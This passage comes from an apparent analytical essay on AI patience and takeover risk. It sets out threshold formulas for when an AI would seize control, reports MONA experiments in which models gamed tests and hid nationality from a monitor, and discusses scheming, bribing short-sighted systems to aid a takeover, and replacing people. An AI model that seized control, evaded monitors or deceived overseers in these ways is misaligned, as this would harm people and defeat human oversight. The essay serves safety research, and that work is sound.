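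Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore partly about what people can verify. Researchers at MIRI, the institute where they work, wrote programs that play a one-round prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. Because the game has only one round, this cooperation doesn't depend on patience. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could reach agreements in a similar way, but that people understand AI systems too poorly to take part. They accept that people could make such deals if they could read a young AI well enough to predict how it would choose as a superintelligence.

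### Would control be worth more than cooperation?

This doesn't explain why an AI would expect v to be so much larger than c. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement of the idea. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to prove theorems can both use more energy and computing power, and both are less likely to achieve their goals if someone switches them off.

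The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea in a longer argument about existential risk, which Thorstad sets out in six premises. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents with other goals that still look attractive to use. Some agents with unintended goals will seek power over people, their combined efforts will disempower humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe. None of the premises is explicitly about patience, but the step to power-seeking is much more plausible for an AI with long-run goals, because acquiring power takes effort and most of its benefits come later.

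Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that does not discount, because it cares only about the final state of the universe. The agent can take resources from one region of the universe to use in another. It trades with a region's inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than force. If it is indifferent to the region where people live, it strips that region whenever doing so yields a net gain in useful resources. Even if it cares a little about people, it still takes their resources when the most it could lose by spoiling their region is less than what it gains elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that how much the agent values the human region is an input to the model. Designers would presumably try to make that value large, and the model gives no reason to expect them to fail.

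The best-known theorem in this area, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2019), shows that keeping options open is the best choice for "most" goals, in a technical sense. Suppose an agent values being shut down more than anything else, and we swap the values it gives to different situations. Shutdown is a single situation, while staying on can lead to many, so at least as many of the swapped versions favor staying on. The theorem depends little on patience, since it holds at every discount factor below 1, and the paper extends the shutdown result to agents that do not discount at all. The paper also conjectures that agents with a δ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but it cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity,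 and that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever the swapped versions would favor. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most goals would favor going to Dreamland. If we think a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

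Patience does matter in a later theorem from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The theorem concerns a trained agent in a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or move on to states that it can revisit repeatedly. If a goal fits the agent's training and favors shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states produces a goal that favors staying on, provided that δ is high enough. An impatient agent might still prefer to shut down, since the valuable state may take a while to reach. If there are nine such states, nine tenths of these goals favor staying on. Concluding that a real agent would probably stay on requires treating all the goals that fit its training as equally likely. Thorstad (2026) finds this implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An AI that has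 learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because albino snakes never came up in training.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He concludes that it contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, such as an AI considering a decisive defection with a high q.

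Thorstad's most important objection concerns agents with more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the threshold formula, v must include everything the agent cares about. If an AI objects to ruling people against their will, that objection lowers v in every period, and if v falls below c, patience makes the AI more cooperative.

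His evidence that AI systems will have such objections is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity, and a system may be able to identify what people consider wrong without giving it much weight in its decisions.

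## The case for training AI systems to disregard the long run

If patience can make permanent control attractive, developers might try to build very impatient AI systems. In an early exchange on an internet forum, one writer wanted people to give any AI they built a steep discount rate, arguing that very patient agents are extremely hard to control through market incentives. Only killing such an agent would work, and the agent would know this, which would make the situation very unstable. An impatient AI would spend its earnings on things it wanted now, and would have to keep dealing with people to earn more.

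On this view, a patient AI is dangerous because it saves. At a return of 5 percent a year, an AI that reinvested all its income would increase its wealth about 130-fold in a century, and eventually it would no longer need to sell anything.

A second writer replied that the machine's power was what mattered. Since it would soon have all the leverage anyway, people should program it to want what they want. The first writer did not count this as control, because people's wishes change and they would need a way to steer the machine later.

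The second writer's objection is strongest when control brings benefits quickly. In the earlier takeover example with a 50 percent chance of success, the system makes the attempt if its δ is above 0.84 per period. An AI that halves the value of a payoff for each month of delay would refuse if each period were a month. It would go ahead if each period were a day, because it gives a payoff one day away about 98 percent of its full weight. A discount rate that looks steep to people may be quite mild for a system that can act and benefit within hours.

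### Steep discounts and fixed cutoffs

A steep discount also fails if the prize is big enough. With a δ of 0.1 per month, the system in the example would still make the attempt if control brought in more than 380 times its income from cooperating. A fixed cutoff avoids this problem because the system counts everything before the end of an episode in full and everything afterward as zero, so a later prize of any size has no effect on its choice.

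The cutoff protects people only if the system cannot seize control and benefit from it before the episode ends. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to prevent this by putting their theoretical agent, BoMAI, on a computer with no connection to the outside world, in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It could perhaps persuade the operator to do something useful to it outside, but by then the episode would be over and its reward could not increase.

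The agent also has to believe this. It learns how the world works from experience, and Cohen and colleagues point out that its experience would fit equally well with the theory that its reward is whatever the operator gives it and the theory that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the number. To prevent this, the designers make BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate theory in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true theory does, since it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they prove that with a strong enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will probably settle on harmless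 theories in the long run.

The proof about BoMAI covers only the agent's eventual behavior, not its early episodes. Another proof establishes that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor it consults while learning. But nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

BoMAI has an advantage over real systems because its designers write down its objective and it calculates what would maximize that objective. Developers of neural networks can put a discount or a cutoff into the training score, but they can't write these into the goals of the finished system. They would face the same difficulty if they tried to make an AI averse to risk, which is another way to make a gamble on control less attractive. Whether today's systems have a stable discount rate at all is an empirical question.

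### Approval in place of results

A system that looks only one step ahead would need some other guidance to be useful for most work. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that their overseer would rate most highly. The agent does not have to think about the distant future, because the overseer can do so when rating an action.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximizes

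r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward possible. MONA trains the system to maximize only

r₁ + A,

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the current action will be for the rest of the task. This is equivalent to setting γ to zero and adding a forecast.

MONA is aimed at reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. Some hacks take a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. Others take several steps, and an early action earns little by itself but sets up a later payoff. A decisive defection is like a multi-step hack, since the system accepts a loss now for a later gain. Under MONA, the early action scores well only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to detect the plot, because an action earns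 nothing extra for preparing for one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this claim. They define a system as having an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it. An ordinary system has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, whereas a MONA system has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA system therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

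### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In two of them, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with two steps per episode.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its programs passed these tests, so its measured score was high, but they did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote better programs. These results are averages over ten training runs with each method. The researchers had told the model at the outset to be a "bad programmer" so that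 it had room to improve.

The loan setting tested whether a model would smuggle information past a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply,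 while the MONA model's performance stayed at about the best level possible without the hidden information.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to do this, but a fully myopic agent never did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the project's released data for a version with neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and did the job as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and did the job as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

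Those results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the model learned to slant its summaries in ways that influenced the frozen copy. Approval has to reflect whether an action looks sensible in advance, because approval based on how things turned out gradually turns the method back into ordinary training.

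In the grid experiment, approval came from a calculation with the right behavior built in. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with simple statistical models that estimated whether an action belonged to an honest or a cheating strategy. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did the job properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The result is weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails also has few opportunities to cheat.

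None of these experiments gave the system a chance at permanent control or a reputation to lose. They are good evidence that myopic training can stop a system from learning to sacrifice reward now for a larger reward later in the same episode, but they can't show whether a system trained this way would ignore a much larger prize outside the episode.

### Long-run goals from short-run training

A system trained on one-hour warehouse shifts might come to want the shelves full indefinitely, since that goal leads to the same work in training as wanting them full only until the shift ends. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a worse possibility: a system with a goal of its own behaves well during training so that developers will not change that goal. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls goals that extend past the end of a training episode "beyond-episode goals" and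 treats them as a precondition for such deception.

Heath cites the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues as a motive for myopic training, at least as a partial countermeasure. A system that cares only about the present episode has no reason to protect its goals for later. Myopic training also works against any system that openly gives up some of its score for the sake of the future. Developers could strengthen this pressure by setting traps, in which a system can gain something after the episode by giving up a little of its present score, and training against any system that does so. The traps would work best on systems that don't yet understand they are in training. A system that recognized a trap could forgo the later gain, and would then look exactly like one that did not care about the future.

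Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes a reason for a system to learn multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that it will have no such hacks. They cite Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training* on the risk that a network learns to optimize for something by itself while it works. If developers also give a model a "character", it may pursue aims that its training never rewarded. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that a network can learn to plan internally if planning helps it score well, even when the training method does not build planning in.

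Training on the overseer's approval can also bring back long-run incentives. If the overseer could predict perfectly how much reward each action would lead to by the end of the task, a system that maximized the current reward plus this prediction would choose the same actions as a system trained on the whole task. Those actions could include steps in a plan that scored well for the wrong reasons.

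Proponents reply that a human overseer would not approve of those plans. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help him finish the task himself, which rules out many good ideas. A less restrictive overseer approves any action that he can see would be useful to the agent. He could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might correctly forecast a high reward without explaining why. The more the approval depends on expert forecasts of success, the more it can reward strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

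This reply is convincing about what training rewards, but less so about the aims the system develops. To predict a far-sighted overseer's approval, a system has to learn a lot about the long-run effects of its actions. It may use that knowledge only to get the overseer's approval at each step, or it may acquire long-run aims during training, and the approval scores would be the same in either case.

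### Would short-sightedness last?

An agent with a constant discount factor has no direct reason to make itself more patient. By its present standards, a more patient future self would wait too long for rewards. It might still make the change if doing so brought an early benefit, for instance because trading partners pay more to deal with patient agents.

Other patterns of discounting are less stable. Suppose an agent gives a payoff n months away the weight 1/(1 + n), and can have 10 paperclips in twelve months or 15 in fourteen. Today the first option is worth 10/13, or about 0.77, and the second is worth 15/15, or 1, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the twelfth month arrives, the 10 paperclips are worth 10 and the 15 are worth only 5, so it takes the 10. Today's agent would therefore make its future self more patient if it could. A constant δ avoids this problem because the two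 payoffs are always two months apart, so their relative value never changes.

An agent with a fixed cutoff at the end of the episode gives no weight to what it will be like afterward. It therefore has no reason to resist people's efforts to keep it short-sighted, but it also has no reason to avoid building a patient successor if doing so would raise its score in the current episode.

Developers are a bigger threat to keeping AI systems short-sighted, because long-range planning is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA, which protects people from strategies they do not understand, would then have blocked a brilliant one.

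A MONA system can still carry out a long task one approved step at a time, just as next-word prediction can produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues believe such a system could exceed human ability, because recognizing a good step is easier than thinking of one. Developers can also let the system optimize over a few steps instead of one. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose failures people can usually detect and correct. They present it as preparation for much stronger systems.

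A company that accepted this loss of performance might lose customers to one that did not. In a 2024 article in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen and four coauthors proposed dealing with long-term planning by law. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that safety tests of a sufficiently capable agent would be either uninformative or dangerous. An agent that recognized a test could behave well until the test ended, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real chance to escape control. They therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to make them.

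A legal ban would remove the competitive disadvantage for companies that obey it. But the ban would be harder to apply to a system that learned long-term planning without being designed for it.

### Petty and decisive defection

Myopia may prevent a takeover because a short-sighted system does not value distant gains. But such a system also has no reason to protect its reputation, so myopia may encourage petty defections, which are breaches that bring a small gain and leave the other side able to respond.

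Suppose the shipping system can exaggerate its workload this month and receive extra computing time worth g. The operators then find out, and reduce its allowance by d in every later month. Honesty is at least as good when

g ≤ δd/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ g/(g + d).

If g is 1 and d is 0.5, the system exaggerates when its δ is below about 0.67. With the figures from the takeover example, it tries to seize control when its δ is above 0.84. Between the two values it does neither, because it values next month enough to protect its allowance but not enough to make a takeover worth attempting.

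There may be no range of δ in which the system avoids both kinds of defection. If exaggerating brings in 4 instead of 1, the system needs a δ of at least 0.89 to stay honest, and any δ that high favors a takeover. Operators can widen the range from both ends. If better security reduces a takeover's chance of success from 50 percent to 20 percent, the system attempts it only with a δ above about 0.95. Penalties that arrive in the same month can make petty defection unattractive at any δ. If exaggerating gains the system 1 but carries a 50 percent chance of an immediate fine of 3, the system loses on average, even if it gives no weight to anything after that month. Deposits like those in the market that Gatta and colleagues model could serve this purpose. Myopic training makes quick detection more important, since the threat of punishment next year has no effect on a myopic system.

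In the programming task of the MONA experiments, a model could commit a petty defection by skipping the problem and writing a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. This takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be easier to detect than multi-step ones, provided developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

BoMAI has the same weakness. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, but they need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can correct their mistakes. In a later episode, the operators could ask for the best argument against an answer, and they could become better judges over time. Accepting this weakness to avoid the risk of a takeover is reasonable if people check the answers before relying on them.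 Otherwise, a convincing but faulty vaccine design could do a lot of harm before anyone found the flaw.

Myopia is also a poor trait in a system that already holds power. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *against discount rates* points out that powerful agents that care little about the future can do it great damage. Thompson's impatient monopolist, which plunders its subjects, is an example. If people voluntarily give a short-sighted system control of an economy, it won't need to plan a takeover, and it will have no reason to preserve anything for later.

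Short-sighted systems would also accept small bribes. Suppose the shipping system earns one unit of computing time a month and would lose its job next month if it sold the access codes to the off switch. With a δ of 0.5, its future income is worth one unit today, so it would sell the codes for slightly more than that. With a δ of 0.99, it would want more than 99 units. A patient AI or person could therefore get many short-sighted systems to help with a takeover that none of them would have attempted alone.

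## Whether victory lasts and whether the defeated are still worth having

Patience leads Thompson's monopolist to spare people, and it leads the shipping system in the takeover example to try to seize control. The same arithmetic produces both results. Any course of action brings some one-time gains and losses, which add up to A, and a lasting income of B per period. Its value is

A + B/(1 − δ).

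Multiplying the value of every course by 1 − δ doesn't change which one is best, and it turns this expression into A(1 − δ) + B. As δ approaches 1, the first term shrinks toward zero, so a patient enough agent chooses the course with the higher lasting income, however large the one-time gains and losses are.

| Choice | Lasting income from holding back | Lasting income after defecting | A very patient agent |
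|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating a partner who uses the grim trigger | 3 | 1 | cooperates |
| Plundering subjects (Thompson) | T = 6 | s = 2 | taxes them |
| Seizing control with q = 0.5 | c = 1 | qv = 5 | makes the attempt |
| Seizing control with q = 0.05 | c = 1 | qv = 0.5 | cooperates |

For a very patient agent, one-time amounts such as the initial gain S and the loss from conflict K decide the choice only if the two lasting incomes are equal.

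Optimists and pessimists can therefore accept the same mathematics. They disagree about whether an AI's lasting income would be higher after a defection than before it. That depends largely on how useful people would still be to the AI and how long its control would last.

### Machines that could replace people

Thompson's monopolist spares people only while its yearly income after plundering them (s) would be lower than its income from taxing them (T). Once machines can fully replace people, it no longer spares them, however patient it is. Thompson treats s as fixed, but an AI could raise it by building machines. Suppose taxing people brings in 6 a year, and for a one-time cost of 50 the AI could build machines that extract 7 a year from the same mines without any people. Replacing people would then earn an extra 1 a year, a 2 percent return on the 50. An AI with a discount rate of 5 percent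 would keep taxing them, while an AI with a discount rate of 1 percent would replace them. Only the patient AI gets rid of people in this example, contrary to Thompson's conclusion that the worst outcome requires a myopic AI.

Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI has better uses for its computing power than mining. This is a partial answer, because people also take up land, energy and water that the AI could use for other things. Comparative advantage does not ensure that people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. Farmers gave up draft horses that could still pull a plow, partly because the land that fed the horses could grow crops for sale.

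The answer could also change over time. If s starts at 2 and grows by 5 percent a year as the AI improves its machines, it reaches 6 after about 23 years. A patient monopolist would tax people for at most that long. In the early years, its restraint would look the same as that of a ruler who would always need them.

### How long control would last

The takeover example assumed that control, once seized, is permanent. Suppose instead that an AI in control loses its power with a hazard of h′ per period, while an AI that cooperates loses its income with a hazard of h. An income that ends with probability h each period lasts 1/h periods on average. An AI with a discount rate of zero therefore values cooperation at c/h. If we leave out the cost K for now, it values an attempt to seize control at qv/h′. It makes the attempt when

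qv/h′ > c/h.

Suppose control brings in no more per period than cooperation (c = v = 1), a takeover attempt has an even chance of success (q = 0.5), and a cooperating AI has a 1% chance of losing its job each period (h = 0.01). Cooperation is then worth 100. If the chance of losing power each period, h′, is 0.001, the attempt is worth 500, because a successful takeover gives the AI 1,000 periods of income on average. If h′ is 0.01, the attempt is worth only 50, because power lasts no longer on average than the job would have, and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. The two options are equally good at h′ = 0.005.

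Less patient agents respond to the same hazards differently. In the following table, the first payoff from control arrives one period after the attempt.

| Discount rate per period | Cooperate | Attempt, h′ = 0.001 | Attempt, h′ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 45.5 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 250 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 50 |

When control is much safer than service, a cooperative AI that becomes more patient will attempt a takeover once its discount rate falls below about 0.8 percent per period. If control is no safer than service, attempting a takeover is the worse choice at every discount rate.

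One-time costs also matter more if control eventually ends. Saklakov found that enough patience overcomes any finite cost of a takeover, but in his model nobody can overthrow the AI afterward. With h′ = 0.001, even an AI that does not discount at all gains only 400 from trying, so a cost above 400 deters it. Operators who cannot make a takeover impossible could therefore still deter a perfectly patient AI by raising the cost of trying, provided the AI's control would not last forever.

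Dangers that control does not remove have a similar effect to impatience. Suppose that each period there is a 1 percent chance that a natural disaster ends the AI's income, whether it rules or serves. Adding this to both hazards reduces the value of cooperation from 100 to 50, and the value of the attempt from 500 to about 45. Cooperation is now slightly better, even though control still protects the AI from all other dangers much better than service does.

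A brief danger to the AI protects people less than a lasting one. If rebels had a 30 percent chance of overthrowing the AI soon after the takeover, and the hazard then fell to 0.001, the attempt would still be worth about 350. The early risk lowers q, the chance of success, while h′ measures how safe the AI is once established.

### Rivals, helpers and subjects

Other AI systems are the most obvious source of a lasting hazard. An AI might disarm people and still face rivals that could fight it, and a patient rival would make the same calculation about overthrowing the new ruler. The ruler can spend part of its income on defense. In the example with h′ = 0.01, suppose spending a fifth of its income in every period would reduce the hazard to 0.002. The attempt would then be worth 0.5 × 0.8/0.002 = 200, twice as much as cooperation. The AI therefore has some control over the hazard after a takeover,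 and a patient AI gains the most from reducing it. If rivals respond by arming themselves, the same spending reduces the hazard less.

The ruler's own helpers might also turn on it. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans (2018) that an AI bent on making paperclips might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might be unable to control. Thompson sets this possibility aside and considers an AI strong enough to control any helper. If a patient AI cannot control its helpers, h′ is high and a takeover gains it little. Being able to control them makes a takeover more attractive, because it removes one of the few dangers that would remain after the AI defeated people.

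Much the same applies to successors. An AI that wanted to rule for centuries would have to repair or redesign itself, and a new version might have different goals. If it replaced itself every ten periods, and each replacement had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, this would add about 1 percent per period to h′, enough to make the attempt a bad choice in the example. But AI systems that cooperate also have successors, whose goals their developers choose. The risk that successors will have different goals therefore counts against a takeover only if the AI would be worse than its developers at preserving its goals.

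Finally, the subjects may be dangerous. Productive people bring a ruler more income, but they can also organize and build weapons. Suppose taxing people brings in 6 a year with a 2 percent yearly chance of a successful revolt, while plundering them brings in an initial haul and then 2 a year, with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a successful revolt. An AI that does not discount the future then expects 6/0.02 = 300 from taxation and 2/0.005 = 400 from plunder, not counting the initial haul. The stationary bandit may therefore have less interest in his subjects' prosperity if it also makes them better able to remove him.

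### Why a longer future can lead to war

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists and political scientists who study war found that caring more about the future can make conflict more wasteful or more likely. This reverses the usual lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that countries can cooperate without binding promises if they care enough about the future. Countries often cannot make such promises to each other because no court or police force can enforce them. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presented a model of long-running conflict in which the outcome became more inefficient as agents valued the future more. Faster potential growth in resources, larger initial resources and more effective means of conflict also increased the waste. The agents in that model spent resources on conflict but had no option to settle. In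 a 2000 article, Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas gave adversaries a choice between war and settlement, and found that war became more likely as the future became more important.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, identified another way patience can hinder agreement. States that want to cooperate have to agree on terms and then keep each other from cheating. A longer shadow of the future makes cheating less attractive, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But it also makes favorable terms more valuable, because a state that gets them benefits for longer.

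Fearon lets two states choose between two versions of a deal. Each prefers a different version, and each can hold out until the other gives in. Suppose the deal is worth 1 a year to both states combined, each state's favorite version is worth D more to it per year than the other version, and the two states together lose L in every year without a deal. If neither gives in immediately, the average delay is

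D/(r(1 + L − D)),

where r is the discount rate. If D is 0.5 and L is 2, the delay averages four years at a discount rate of 5 percent and twenty years at 1 percent. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

The result of this model suggests that patient parties would find it hard to agree on a permanent division of resources between people and AI systems. Fearon found that states settle sooner when the deal will matter for only a short time, which is a reason to prefer temporary agreements that both sides can renegotiate. The result doesn't show that patient parties attack, because neither state in the model can eliminate the other and both still want a deal in the end.

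### A test with a declining power

In 1995, Fearon had described a more direct route to war. If one side expects to become weaker, it may fight now while its chances are good. The rising side could prevent this by promising not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise. The more the declining side cares about the future, the more it has to fear from the rising side's strength.

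This is difficult to test on real wars because researchers have no good way to measure how much national leaders care about the future. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested it in a laboratory instead. In each period, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, each player lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource in that period and every later one. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 percent chance from the second period on. B was therefore the declining power and had to decide whether to fight while still the favorite.

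For self-interested players who understand the game, B rejects every offer in the first period when

δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, and k is B's cost of fighting. With Tingley's numbers, the two sides are equal at δ = 0.5. He ran the game with a 30 percent chance of continuing after each period and with a 70 percent chance, using 36 participants for each. According to the theory, B should accept a good enough first offer in the short game and reject all first offers in the long one.

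Participants went through the whole experiment twice. The first time, they rejected 55 percent of first offers in the short game and 54 percent in the long one. The second time, they rejected 51 percent in the short game and 63 percent in the long one. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The difference was clearer for generous offers, which gave B at least 0.7 of the resource. Participants rejected 35 percent of these in the short game and 61 percent in the long one.

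Participants rejected offers in the short game far more often than the theory predicts. One reason may be that first offers in that game averaged only 0.63 in the second round of the experiment, below the predicted 0.73. Participants seem to have learned with practice that a longer future made fighting more attractive. Tingley also ran the long game with students in a game theory course, some of whom had already heard a lecture on repeated games. The lecture taught them that repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to accept offers.

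Either the AI or humans can be the declining side. The shipping system is declining because engineers will soon patch the flaw that gives it a chance to take control. People who expect AI systems to become much stronger are also a declining power. If they care a great deal about the distant future, they have more reason to shut those systems down early, and an AI that anticipates this has more reason to act first.

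### The cost of staying armed

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two adversaries, neither of which has to be in decline, that compete for a prize in every period. Each must spend an amount e on arms in every period to maintain its position. They can settle by dividing the prize, but then they have to arm again in the next period. If they fight, they destroy an amount D of the current prize. The winner takes what is left, receives the whole prize in every later period and never has to arm again. The loser gets nothing from then on.

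Since the adversaries can bargain, they settle whenever peace leaves them more to share than war does. War costs them D once. From the next period on, it saves the 2e that they would have spent on arms in each period of peace. This saving is worth 2eδ/(1 − δ), so they fight when

2eδ/(1 − δ) > D, or δ > D/(2e + D).

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, the prize was 100, arms cost each side 30, and a fight destroyed 30. The threshold is then 30/90, or one third.

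If arms cost nothing, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so the adversaries settle at every δ below 1, because war would destroy part of the prize without saving any spending on arms. Patience leads to war in this model because peace requires repeated spending on arms, which victory ends. This can happen even if neither side expects winning to bring a larger prize than the two could have divided peacefully.

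War is also less tempting if the winner has to stay armed. If the winner still spends 30 in every period to keep out new challengers, war saves only 30 per period instead of 60, and the patience threshold rises from one third to one half. If the winner has to spend the full 60, war saves nothing and no amount of patience leads to it. In *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) similarly assume that the victor in a fight between two groups over a country's land keeps it forever, but they warn that this assumption is "not innocuous". If the loser could fight again, the cost of later conflicts might remove the advantage of war over settlement. McBride and Skaperdas report similar results from their earlier work, in which an adversary had to lose a series of smaller conflicts before it was out of contention, so a single decisive battle is not essential.

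Patience can also make peace more expensive. When McBride and Skaperdas let the adversaries choose how much to spend on arms, both spent more as the discount factor δ rose, because the winner of a fight would get the prize in every later period. If a fight destroys half of the current period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the amount at stake from 9.5 to 19.5 times one period's prize, and spending on arms rises in proportion.

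Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that war need not be a reasonable gamble for both sides, as it was in the basic version of this model. In their model, open conflict is always an equilibrium, and it is more likely to be the only one when the groups give more weight to the future, even in cases where both would be better off settling. One group may be unable to rely on a settlement because the other could gain by arming more heavily or attacking.

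### Students who could eliminate each other

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers paired the students and told them the chance that each match would continue for another round. Each student then chose once between "split" and "flip", neutral names for settling and fighting. If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round (50 minus 30 for arms). If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterward.

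| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Matches settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose to settle much more often than they reached a settlement, because one student could start a fight alone. The large change came between matches that ended after one round and matches that might continue. The rise from 63 to 66 percent was too small to distinguish from chance, although the expected gain from fighting grew from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may have avoided fighting because they disliked risk.

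The pattern held in each of the three sessions, whether the chance of continuing went up or down during the session. Of the 72 students, 39 fought more often at both of the higher probabilities than in single-round matches, five never fought, and three always did. In a questionnaire afterward, 52 students wrote that they had become more likely to fight as the chance of continuing rose and explained why. Two thirds of them had followed the predicted pattern, compared with a fifth of the others. This suggests that understanding the payoffs led students to fight more, although some may have thought of the explanation only when the researchers asked.

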